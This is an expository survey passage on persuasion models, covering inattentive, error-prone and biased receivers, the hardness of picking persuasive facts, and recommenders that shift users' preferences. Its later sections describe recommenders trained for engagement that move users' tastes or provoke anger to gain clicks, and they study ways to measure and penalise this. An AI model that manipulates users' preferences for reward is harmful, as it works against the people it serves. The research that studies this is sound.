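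Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, work this out for a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The right answer to each question is true (1), uncertain (0) or false (−1), the student may give any number in between, and he loses the square of his distance from the right answer. It is worth his while to keep two messages apart if

$$|a-a'|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert \nu-\nu'\rVert$$

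where *a* and *a′* are the answers he would give after each message, and ν and ν′ are the beliefs that each leaves him with. Telling "true" from "false" changes his answer by 2, while telling "true" from "uncertain" changes it by only 1. The distance between the beliefs is √2 in both cases. He will therefore make the finer distinction only if κ is at most 0.5, but the coarser one up to κ = 2.

Between those values, a student who sees every answer will not take it all in, and the teacher can sometimes raise his score by withholding information. When attention takes fairly little effort, she presents some true or false answers as uncertain. When it takes a lot, she presents the uncertain answers as leaning one way or the other. A test for manipulation based only on withheld or distorted information would count her as a manipulator, even though his score improves.

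### Choosing whether to attend at all

*Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025; revised 2026) gives the receiver a cruder choice. She decides how much effort to make, and her effort is the probability that she takes in the message. Otherwise she misses it entirely. This model suits advertisements and news, where the sender has to win attention before he can persuade anyone.

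Suppose that reading the report lowers the judge's utility by 0.05, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. For her to read it, the report must make her right in at least 75 cases out of 100 instead of 70. It can therefore recommend convicting at most 25 innocent defendants, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to 55%. Dall'Ara proves a more general result for displays that reveal low quality but don't distinguish among qualities above some threshold, as with the shop's inflated praise. In equilibrium, such displays give more information when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none.

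The receivers in Dall'Ara's model differ in how much effort attention takes them and in how good their alternatives are, and the sender knows neither. People whose alternative is about as good as the average product have the most to learn, while those who are nearly sure what they will do have little reason to look. Dall'Ara shows that the sender gains nothing by offering people a menu of displays to choose from, because some single display would lead each person to the same choice they would make with the menu. The theorem covers people who report their own type, so it does not rule out gains from personalization when a system infers someone's alternatives from her browsing history and picks the display for her.

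### Whether exploiting inattention exploits irrationality

The buyer in the shop makes no error of reasoning. She knows how the shop labels its products, her beliefs are right on average, and she ignores a distinction only when attending to it would take more effort than it is worth. Arguably, a shop that profits from her slips is exploiting her limited time, and having limited time is not irrational. Detailed warnings support this view. She can always treat the −2 and −6 labels as one with no extra effort, so splitting them cannot leave her worse off by her own accounting. In the table, she loses a little value on her purchases compared with plain advice but saves more than that in effort.

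The opposing argument doesn't need the buyer to be irrational. The shop adds the detail because she will make mistakes that are predictable enough to plan around. She can also fairly be said to err if the benchmark allows for her limits. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020) provide such a benchmark in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*. It is what the receiver would learn if she controlled the information herself and attention were still costly. For the shop's buyer, this is full detail, worth 0.99. Inflated praise leaves her with less than half of that, even though every choice she makes is optimal.

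A sender can also make information take more effort to understand. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) models a firm that decides how hard its product information is to process. The firm may encourage buyers to learn only partially about the product, which keeps sales up but leads buyers to make mistakes. The model accounts for fine print and hidden add-ons. A buyer who responds to fine print as well as anyone could is still worse off than if the firm had printed the terms clearly.

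The choice of benchmark therefore matters more than her rationality. Awkwardly, even the benchmark that allows for her limits ranks the kind adviser's plain advice, at 0.95, just below the detailed warnings. If only the value of her purchases counts, plain advice ranks first, but detailed warnings then rank above full detail. The difference between the adviser and the shop in these comparisons is that the shop profits when she buys something bad.

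Models differ on whether competition protects a person for whom attention is costly. Jain and Whitmeyer describe doctors choosing between rival drugs, and cite an estimate that skimming one month's research relevant to general practice would take 600 hours. In their model, when attention is costly enough, two competing firms can each reveal as much as the doctor would choose to learn, because if one firm held back, she would turn to its rival's information. Persson (2013), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, finds instead that competing suppliers can overload a person and leave her knowing less.

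All of these receivers know the sender's rule, but real buyers often don't. Suppose the shop switches from plain advice to inflated praise and the buyer keeps reading its labels as before. Sales rise to 685 per 1,000 visits instead of 607, and 295 of those purchases are bad. Her belief about the label is now false, so this part of her loss comes from an error by any standard.

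## Persuading people who choose with error or cannot compute enough

A buyer who trusts a label after the shop has changed its meaning misunderstands the evidence. People also make mistakes after weighing the evidence, by choosing an option that is worse according to their own beliefs. When these mistakes are random, they can leave the sender much worse off.

### A judge who sometimes slips

Suppose that the judge in the prosecutor example follows softmax choice. A right verdict is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. If she thinks the defendant is guilty with probability *q*, convicting is worth *q* and acquitting is worth 1 − *q*, so at a precision of 5 she convicts with probability

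$$c(q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5(2q-1)}}$$

This is 0.7% when she is certain of innocence, 12% at her prior of 0.3, and 50% when she thinks guilt and innocence equally likely.

The prosecutor's best investigation still produces one of two reports. One clears the defendant for certain, and the other leaves the judge with some belief *q*. Her beliefs must average 0.3, so the incriminating report comes up in a share 0.3/*q* of cases. The overall conviction rate is

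$$C(q)=\frac{0.3}{q}\,c(q)+\Big(1-\frac{0.3}{q}\Big)c(0)=c(0)+0.3\,\frac{c(q)-c(0)}{q}$$

The last fraction is the slope of a straight line from the curve's height at 0 to its height at *q*. The line is steepest where it just touches the curve, at *q* ≈ 0.68. At that point, *c(q)* is 0.85 and the slope is 1.25, so the conviction rate is 0.007 + 0.3 × 1.25, or about 38%, compared with 60% for an error-free judge.

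The prosecutor does worse with a softmax judge because he has to give her stronger evidence. The investigation that works on an error-free judge leaves the judge exactly undecided about 60 of every 100 defendants, and a softmax judge convicts only half of those 60. To get more convictions, he must incriminate fewer innocent people, about 14 of every 100 defendants instead of 30. The softmax judge therefore reaches the right verdict 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the error-free judge.

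| Precision | Convicted with no investigation | Belief after the incriminating report | Convicted with the prosecutor's best investigation | Right verdicts with that investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.74 | 41% | 66% |
| 5 | 12% | 0.68 | 38% | 83% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.58 | 50% | 78% |
| No error | 0% | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |

At a precision of 1, the judge convicts many people, but nearly all of those convictions result from random error in her choices, and the investigation raises the conviction rate by only one percentage point. At a precision of 20, it raises the rate by 50 points. Error therefore doesn't necessarily make a person easier to exploit. Here the prosecutor can exploit how reliably the judge acts once her belief crosses a threshold.

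### Designing for a receiver of unknown precision

Feng and colleagues prove several general results for softmax receivers who choose between two actions, such as buying and not buying. If the sender cares only about whether the receiver buys, his best signal puts the best products under one label and reveals every other product exactly. Putting all the others under a single "don't buy" label would work just as well with an error-free buyer, but it loses sales with a softmax buyer, for the same reason that plain advice sold less than detailed warnings to the inattentive buyer. This loss can grow in proportion to the number of kinds of product. They also prove that the best signal reveals more when the receiver is less precise.

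A sender who doesn't know how precisely the receiver chooses can use the signal designed for an error-free receiver, provided that it reveals the bad cases separately. He then gets at least half of what he could get if he knew her precision. The signal leaves her at worst indifferent about the cases it lumps together, so she acts on them at least half the time, and even the best signal could at most get her to act on them every time. In the judge example, he gets 30% instead of 38%.

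This guarantee no longer holds when the sender also cares about which product she buys, as a video platform does when some videos earn more than others. In Feng and colleagues' example, two products are equally common, buying them leaves the buyer worse off by 1 and 2, and the seller earns money only on the worse one. His best plan is to give some of the worse products the same signal as the less bad ones. He should do this for about 13% of them at a precision of 10, and about 1% at a precision of 100. If he used 13% with the more precise buyer, he would earn less than a thousandth of the maximum. They also prove that, for any fixed factor, no single signal earns within that factor of the best one at every precision. However, this result concerns ratios of very small amounts. Even at a precision of 10, the best signal sells the profitable product only about once in a million visits. If there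 are only two kinds of product and the precision is high enough, knowing the precision to within a factor *K* limits the seller's shortfall to a factor proportional to *K*.

Softmax is one of many rules under which the chance of buying rises with apparent value. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) allows any such rule but restricts the sender. The buyer cares about the sum of several independent parts, and a separate source reports on each part without seeing the others. Suppose there are two parts, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −2, and she buys if the expected total is at least 0. A sender who sees both parts can persuade her 75% of the time by sending the same report unless both are bad. Separate sources can manage only 60%. However many parts there are, if a sender who sees them all could succeed with probability *V*, separate sources can succeed with probability at least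 *V*²/144. When the sender doesn't know how the buyer responds to value, one fixed set of reports still does almost as well. Because the constant 1/144 is so small, these results mainly show that splitting up the information does not eliminate persuasion.

### Choices that are only roughly best

A softmax model specifies how often the receiver makes each mistake. A weaker assumption is that she usually picks an option close to the best one, and *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) shows that this covers softmax choice as well as certain mistakes in updating. In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, Yang and Zhang (2024) assume that she may choose any action whose value is within δ of the best, and that the sender plans for the one that is worst for him.

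If δ is 0.1, the prosecutor can count on a conviction only when acquitting is worth at least 0.1 less to the judge than convicting, which requires a belief of 0.55. He can then guarantee the conviction of 0.3/0.55, or about 55%, of defendants. The original investigation guarantees him no convictions, because it raises the judge's belief only to 0.5. A softmax judge would still convict half of the defendants at that belief. The results differ because Yang and Zhang's sender assumes the judge will acquit whenever the gap is smaller than δ.

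As with inattentive receivers, the sender can lose by replacing his evidence with a recommended action. In Yang and Zhang's example, the sender and receiver both want her to match one of two actions to one of two equally likely states. In a very rare third state, neither action yields a payoff. The tolerance δ is so large that she might take the wrong action unless she is certain of the state. A sender with only two messages must also use one of them for the rare state. That message then leaves her uncertain, which can halve his payoff. A third message for the rare state avoids nearly all of the loss.

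Caution can have a similar effect without any error. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, studies a receiver who judges an action by the average of its worst outcomes. Suppose a regulator approves any product whose worst half of outcomes, by probability, averages at least 0. She approves a product that always yields 0, and one that yields 3 three times in four and −3 otherwise, because the worst half of the second is split evenly between 3 and −3. But if the sender gives the same report for both products and they are equally likely, the worst half averages −0.75, and she rejects them. Chen shows that the sender can avoid this by sending a separate message for each combination of the action he recommends and the bad outcomes that matter to her.

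### People who misread the evidence

A softmax judge forms the correct belief but acts on it unreliably. Experiments also find that some people form systematically wrong beliefs. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies a large class of these errors, in which the receiver's belief depends only on her prior and the correct Bayesian posterior. The sender can then solve the usual persuasion problem by replacing each correct belief with the distorted belief the receiver will hold and working out how she will act on it.

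*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) applies this to the prosecutor. If the correct belief is *q*, the judge's belief moves from 0.3 to 0.3 + α(*q* − 0.3). At α = 0.5 she underreacts, moving only half as far as she should. She then convicts only if the correct probability of guilt is at least 0.7, which limits the prosecutor to a 43% chance of conviction. At α = 1.5 she overreacts and convicts at a correct probability of about 0.43, which raises his chance to 69%.

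The overreacting judge is right about only 61 defendants in 100. She would have been right about 70 if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone, so the free information made her decisions worse. That cannot happen on average to someone who updates correctly and chooses without error. The underreacting judge gets 87 right, again because the prosecutor has to offer better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar effect for customers, who may end up better off if they read product information with a bias against the product.

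A receiver who never changes her mind is the worst for the sender, and one who adopts any belief he suggests is the best. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, between these extremes, no two updating rules in their class with invertible distortions can be ranked by how well the sender does across all possible payoffs, even when one of them is Bayes' rule.

Another common mistake is base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how likely something was beforehand. The correct calculation multiplies the prior odds of guilt, 3 to 7 or 0.43, by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the judge instead uses the square root of the prior odds, 0.65. The prosecutor can then incriminate 65% of the innocent defendants along with all the guilty ones, for a conviction rate of 76%. He can do better by sending two reports. The judge should ignore a first report that contains no evidence, but she updates on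 it anyway, and discounting her prior raises her belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.40. She discounts again when she reads the second report, so an incriminating report designed to exploit this brings the conviction rate to 87%. Kobayashi proves that splitting the evidence in two helps the sender whenever the receiver underweights her prior and harms him when she overweights it, however strongly she reacts to the evidence itself.

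Timing can also matter when the judge underreacts to evidence. Kobayashi gives a two-step plan that leaves the prosecutor worse off than a single report, but *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) finds that senders often gain from presenting evidence to such receivers in sequence. The results are compatible because Kobayashi's example fixes the first report, and a different first report can help. If the first report incriminates all the guilty and about a third of the innocent, and a second report narrows the group further, the prosecutor's conviction rate rises from 42.9% to 43.4%.

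People are much more vulnerable if they neglect correlation, treating repeated copies of one piece of evidence as independent. Suppose that a test incriminates all guilty defendants and 90% of innocent ones. One incriminating result should raise the judge's belief in guilt only from 0.30 to 0.32. But if nine witnesses truthfully repeat the same result and she counts each of them separately, her belief passes 0.5 and she convicts 93% of all defendants. The prosecutor can bring the conviction rate as close to 100% as he likes by using weaker tests and more witnesses. De Clippel and Zhang report that Levy, de Barreda and Razin proved a general version, in which the sender gets close to his ideal outcome. De Clippel and Zhang's own method does not cover this mistake, because the judge's belief depends on how the sender packages the evidence as well as on what the evidence implies.

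### Finding an argument and accepting one

The senders above design evidence before they know what it will show. Advocates more often have a fixed set of true facts and choose which to mention. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asks how much computation this takes. The problem is to decide whether any selection from a given list of facts would raise the listener's belief in a claim to a target level. With 40 facts there are about a trillion possible selections.

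Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so that a quick method for solving it would solve them all. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

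Checking a selection of facts is easy, since one only has to rule out every possibility that conflicts with them and see how much of the remaining probability favors the claim. To prove that finding a selection is hard, one shows that a problem already known to be NP-complete can be translated into a persuasion problem. Wojtowicz uses exact cover, the problem of choosing sets so that every element belongs to exactly one of them. His published proof has a gap. The construction ensures that no element belongs to all of the chosen sets, but it needed to ensure that no element belongs to two. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet the weaker condition but contain no exact cover. Revealing everything is always best in his construction, so finding the best selection requires no search.

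The theorem is still true, and it can be proved using set cover, another NP-complete problem. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether a given number of sets is enough to include every element. Here each element stands for an objection to the claim, and each set for a fact that answers some of the objections. Suppose there are ten facts and ten equally likely ways for the claim to be true, and each fact rules out a different one of those ways. For each objection there is also a way for the claim to be false that is ten times as likely, and only a fact that answers the objection rules it out. There is one more way for the claim to be false, as likely as each of the true ones, that no fact rules out. If four facts answer all the objections, six favorable possibilities remain against one, and the listener believes the claim with probability 6/7. If it takes five facts, she reaches only 5/6,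 and if any objection is left unanswered, she stays below 1/2. Deciding whether her belief can reach 6/7 therefore means deciding whether four facts can answer every objection. How much each fact helps depends on which others she has seen, which is also how Wojtowicz explains the difficulty.

Wojtowicz compares persuasive arguments to mathematical proofs, which are hard to find and easy to check. He thinks this helps explain why law, politics and advertising have needed so much skilled labor, and why people accept other people's arguments even about public facts. However, the theorem concerns the worst case. If the facts are independent, the advocate can just mention every fact that favors the claim, and Wojtowicz gives a similar example in which cherry-picking from random measurements is easy. A human or machine advocate may also need only a good argument, not the best one.

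The explanation of why listeners give in is weaker. In this model, a person with all the facts could work out the right belief from the whole list as easily as she could check one argument. The long search is for a misleading or flattering selection, which she has no need to find. She is vulnerable because, unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, she updates on the facts she hears without asking why the advocate left out the rest.

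### Whose computation is limited

Most other results on the complexity of persuasion also concern the sender. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) proves that computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard when the receiver chooses among actions whose payoffs are independent but follow different distributions. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that if the sender can use only a limited number of messages, getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard. This is also NP-hard when the sender doesn't know the receiver's preferences. With a single receiver, however, *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) shows that this difficulty no longer arises if the receiver reports her type and the sender commits in advance to a signal for each possible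 report.

The sender's problem is also harder when receivers choose only roughly the best action. In Yang and Zhang's model, the sender may need a separate message for each combination of the receiver's best action and a set of actions she might take instead. With ten actions, there are 5,120 combinations. Yang and Zhang give efficient algorithms for cases with few actions or few states, and prove that no efficient algorithm can solve every case exactly unless P = NP. Chen's cautious receiver does not add this difficulty if her attitude to risk is given as an explicit list of conditions, but the problem becomes NP-hard if a compact rule replaces a very long list.

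In all of these models, the receiver works out her own beliefs instantly and without effort. Few models limit how much the receiver can compute. Wojtowicz cites work by Aragones and colleagues that uses complexity to explain why people absorb public information incompletely, but that work doesn't model a sender exploiting them. Rational inattention limits how much of a message the receiver takes in, but she still draws every conclusion correctly from what she perceives. These models leave out an obvious form of manipulation, in which a firm publishes its safety data in a form that would take centuries of computing to decode. The standard model would treat the firm's customers as fully informed.

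## Measuring and penalizing the preference shifts a recommender causes

In the persuasion models, a sender changes the receiver's beliefs but not her preferences. A recommender that someone uses every day may change her preferences too, and engagement figures would not show it. If a recommender replaced all of a viewer's interests with new ones and she clicked just as often, it would earn the same reward.

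In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before deploying a new recommender, a platform should predict how it would change users' preferences. The platform could then train the recommender to avoid changes that depart too far from a reference point.

### The simulated user

The model represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a vector *u<sub>t</sub>* and an item as a vector *x*. Her engagement with the item is the dot product *x · u<sub>t</sub>*. In the simulations, both vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. If her preference vector points to 130°, her engagement is 1 with an item at 130°, 0.5 with an item 60° away, and −1 with an item in the opposite direction.

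At each step, the recommender shows her a slate, which in the simulations is a mixture of 36 kinds of content. If *s<sub>t</sub>(x)* is the share of kind *x* in the slate, she picks it with probability

$$P(x\mid s_t,u_t)\ \propto\ s_t(x)\,e^{\beta\,x\cdot u_t}$$

This is softmax choice weighted by how common each kind is. She has to pick something because the simulation has no option to close the app.

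The user's precision β depends on what she currently likes, with a peak of 1 at a preference of 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. For a feed with equal amounts of everything, the formula implies an average engagement of about 0.45 per item for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°, who more reliably picks what she likes. A recommender that counts future engagement therefore gains by moving people to 270°. The simulated users start near 130°, much closer to the lower peak.

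Her next preference depends on a hidden state made up of her current preference and her belief about what the feed will show. She predicts the next feed by cubing each item's share of the current one and rescaling the results to total 100%, which exaggerates the common items. If half the feed is cooking and a quarter each is sport and news, she expects 80% cooking. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind.

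The rule for changing preferences comes from economics. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) models people as adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences, and as weighing their current worldview against a possible new one. Carroll and colleagues' simulated user gives a weight of 0.9 to her current preference and 0.1 to the new one. Suppose she is at 130° and expects only items at 190°. If she keeps her preference, each item is worth 0.5 to her. If she adopts 190°, each is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. She picks her next preference by another softmax choice over these values, so her preference tends to drift towards the items she expects to see.

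With a more varied feed, the weight on her current preference matters only if she imagines the item she would pick after changing, as in Bernheim and colleagues' formula. In Carroll and colleagues' printed version, the item is drawn from the expected feed alone, so the first term is the same whichever preference she adopts.

### Predicting tastes under a recommender nobody has deployed

A platform can observe the slates it shows and the choices users make, but not their preferences. Many earlier simulations used hand-written rules for how tastes change. One such rule is biased assimilation, which *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes as people updating towards views close to those they already hold. Carroll and colleagues instead train a neural network to learn the rules from recorded behavior.

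The network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her current preference. The softmax formula then turns this distribution and the next slate into a probability for each item, and training raises the probability of the item she picked. The training data doesn't include true preferences, but if a user keeps choosing cooking videos from feeds that contain few of them, the network can predict her choices well only by inferring that she likes cooking.

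To forecast a new recommender's effects, the researchers sample a slate from the recommender and a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the user's history, and repeat. They average many such runs to predict the user's tastes at each future step.

A forecast that starts today misses any changes the old recommender may already have caused in the user. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer her initial preference from her later behavior, and a third to simulate how that preference would have developed under another recommender.

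They simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training. In half of the histories, the recommender showed a slate concentrated on a randomly chosen kind of content at every step. In the other half, it showed an even mixture 80% of the time. The network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. Its reconstructions of what would have happened under another recommender were somewhat worse. The main test of generalization, predicting tastes under purely random recommendations, was fairly easy because much of the training data came from nearly random feeds.

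The method requires the choice formula in advance, because different preferences can produce identical choices under different formulas, as with the two viewers who both watched a sixth episode, one out of sunk cost and the other out of fondness. In the simulations, a moderately wrong formula did little harm, and a wrong formula predicted choices less well, which a platform could notice. It may be harder to notice when users click strategically to steer their future feed. As *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) points out, users' tastes need not change when they do this, so a network that assumes sincere choices could mistake strategic clicking for a preference shift.

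### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" they are willing to trust and flag any recommender whose effects differ greatly from them, rather than trying to define a bad preference shift. This method is deliberately cautious, and they accept that it will flag some harmless systems.

Their first reference point is the user's initial preference, which they call very crude. The second is her natural shift. Ideally, this is how her tastes would develop if she knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. Nobody can observe such a user, so they substitute one who receives random recommendations.

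To compare a recommender with either reference point, they add up

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the item she picked under the recommender and *u<sub>t</sub>*<sup>safe</sup> is the preference she would have had in the reference case. Each term is the difference between how much she enjoys the item and how much her reference self would have enjoyed it. If she has moved from 130° to 270° and picks an item at 270°, the term for her initial preference is 1 − cos 140°, or about 1.77.

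*D* doesn't measure how far her tastes have moved, although they call it a distance. If her tastes have moved from 130° to 190° and she picks an item at 160°, her reference self and her current self both value it at 0.87, so *D* is zero. *D* can also be negative, when her reference self would have liked the item better than she does.

The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Because each *D* itself contains engagement, the terms rearrange, up to a constant factor, into

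$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t+\nu_1'\,x_t\cdot u_0+\nu_2'\,x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right],\qquad \nu_i'=\frac{\nu_i}{1-\nu_1-\nu_2}$$

provided that ν₁ + ν₂ is less than 1. Here *u*<sub>0</sub> is her initial preference and *u<sub>t</sub>*<sup>rnd</sup> is her preference under random recommendations. The experiments weight the three terms equally, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. The penalized recommender is therefore trying to please three versions of the same person, namely the user as she is now, as she was when she arrived, and as she would have been with a random feed. (The paper's pseudocode prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward shifts. The derivation has the minus sign.)

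### Results of the simulation

Carroll and colleagues trained four recommenders by reinforcement learning, two myopic (discount factor 0) and two with a long horizon (discount factor 0.99). One recommender in each pair used the penalized objective. The results below are totals over a simulated user's history, averaged over 1,000 histories.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
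|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current preference (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preference | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Her preference under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It did this by moving users into one region of the circle, far from where they began. Under random recommendations, users drifted towards the other peak instead. The content they ended up choosing under the long-horizon system had about zero value according to their initial preferences. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

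With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept users' tastes closer to both reference points. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight, but the penalized system's engagement score of 5.28 is 30% below the unpenalized system's and 8% below the myopic system's. Its content also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so *D* for the initial preference is −0.93. Users' tastes had shifted somewhat despite the penalty, and the system kept serving content suited to their old ones.

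These four systems trained directly on the simulated users, as if a platform could experiment freely on real people. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon systems on the learned user model instead, the penalized one still did far better on the summed metric, scoring 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized one.

The learned model was much less accurate for the unpenalized systems. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for the one that scored 3.36 and 8.91 for the one that scored 6.33, while its estimates for the penalized systems were off by no more than 1.2. A platform using this method would have correctly ranked the penalized systems above the unpenalized ones, but would have underestimated the damage from the unpenalized ones. The larger errors probably arise because feeds that change people a lot take them into situations that the recorded data seldom cover.

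### What the simulation can support

The penalized system's high sum shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the penalty is good for users, because Carroll and colleagues trained that system to maximize the sum. The ranking of the two unpenalized systems is more informative, since neither was trained on the sum and the metric separated them. Even so, the judgment that the long-horizon system's effects were undesirable came from looking at plots of where preferences went. An independent test would need another standard, such as whether users later endorsed the change.

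Carroll and colleagues also built the incentive into the simulation. They made choices less noisy for people with certain tastes so that a long-horizon system would benefit from shifting people's preferences, and they say that not all real settings will have this property. The simulation therefore shows what the method does when such an incentive exists, but not how common the incentive is. Research on user tampering derives the incentive from the system's causal structure.

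It is also hard to say what mistake the simulated users make. They adopt new preferences because they expect to enjoy the feed more with them, and at 270° they do. They also choose more reliably there, so the recommender benefits from making people err less, much as the prosecutor gained from a judge who acted reliably. Their only clear error is the exaggerated belief about the next feed, and neither the distance nor the penalty measures it separately. Even that belief becomes roughly true if the recommender keeps showing the same kind of content.

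The Mirror benchmark in *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) does simulate users' errors explicitly. Each simulated user first scores every item in isolation, before any recommender has influenced her, and these scores define her favorites. Zhu and colleagues call a recommender manipulative if it gets more clicks but a smaller share of them go to favorites. In four simulated environments, two of them built from data, algorithms with more clicks generally manipulated more by this measure. Algorithms that arranged whole lists did so partly by placing an item next to similar but worse ones, which makes people more likely to choose it. Algorithms trained on records from a manipulative predecessor also tended to be more manipulative.

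Mirror's reference point is a user who looks at one item at a time. Random recommendations are harder to defend as a model of life without the recommender. Someone without a video feed would search, ask friends or do something else, and someone with a random feed would probably leave. The simulated users can't leave, and the simulated catalogue contains equal amounts of every kind of content. In a real catalogue, random picks would reflect whatever creators had made, often with the existing recommender in mind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget that limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any one step. It also measures shifts against a reference recommender, and it notes that the appropriate reference depends on cultural and developmental context. Whether natural shifts are a good standard at all is a question for the general analysis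 of changing preferences.

### Evidence from real users

Experiments with real users more often compare the algorithm with a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of the social network X in 2023 to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Partisanship and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

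Among the roughly 3,760 who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the algorithm having led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. Any method that compares a recommender with its absence can therefore miss earlier influence if it is run only on existing users. Carroll and colleagues' networks for reconstructing a user's initial preference address this problem, but they need records from before or soon after the user joined. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the study, so differences between the people may explain some of the asymmetry.

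The experiment shows that the algorithm shifted opinions, but not that it gained engagement by shifting them. Platforms are better placed to investigate this because they can keep comparison groups for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a comparison group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. It measured which politicians' posts the algorithm amplified, but not users' opinions, and found that the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

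The experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) may be the closest thing to a random recommender on a real platform. It replaced the platform's estimate of each treated user's tastes with randomly drawn numbers. Those numbers clustered around the average user's tastes, so treated users saw something closer to a feed for a typical person than to a random sample of posts.

Even a randomized experiment may not show whether a preference changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed some users videos of celebrities urging them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and total engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos, and that the recommender, which had been showing too few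 of them, then showed more. The viewing records could have been the same if the campaign had created the taste.

Reactions can also fade before they amount to a preference shift. In a field experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), showing people more posts expressing partisan animosity raised their reported anger by about five points while they browsed, and showing fewer lowered it by about as much. Neither effect was significant after the experiment.

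Much of the other field evidence concerns consumption. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024), for example, describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which personalized recommendations led to more searches and clicks than a list of popular products. Researchers outside the companies also have limited data. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) tried to test whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder over time for customers to change their preferences, but could use only a biased fraction of the data the recommender learns from.

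No platform seems to have published a report of training its live recommender with a preference-shift penalty, although a company could do so without announcing it. Published production tests use other measures of success. *DrEM* (2026) tested a new ranking method on 5.1% of a short-video platform's main traffic for seven days. Its "user satisfaction" metrics were retention, time spent in the app, and counts of actions such as views, likes and follows. Retention rose by about 0.02%. These figures could have come from changing what users liked or from serving their existing tastes better.

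## User tampering and the causal incentive to change the user

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues gave their simulated recommender an incentive to change users by making users with certain tastes choose more reliably. Whether a real system has such an incentive depends on how its choices lead to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents this with causal influence diagrams, which let an analyst look for the incentive before training.

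### Posts, opinion and clicks

A causal influence diagram has decision nodes for what the system chooses, utility nodes for its reward, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, and an arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it chooses. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinion, and both affect her clicks.

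Suppose the recommender shows one post, either political or apolitical. The user clicks the apolitical post 40% of the time in any mood. She clicks the political one 30% of the time when calm and 60% when angry, and seeing it makes her angry. A recommender that maximizes clicks therefore shows the political post. The numbers are invented, but Everitt and colleagues raise the similar possibility that posts which stir strong emotions make a user's clicks easier to predict.

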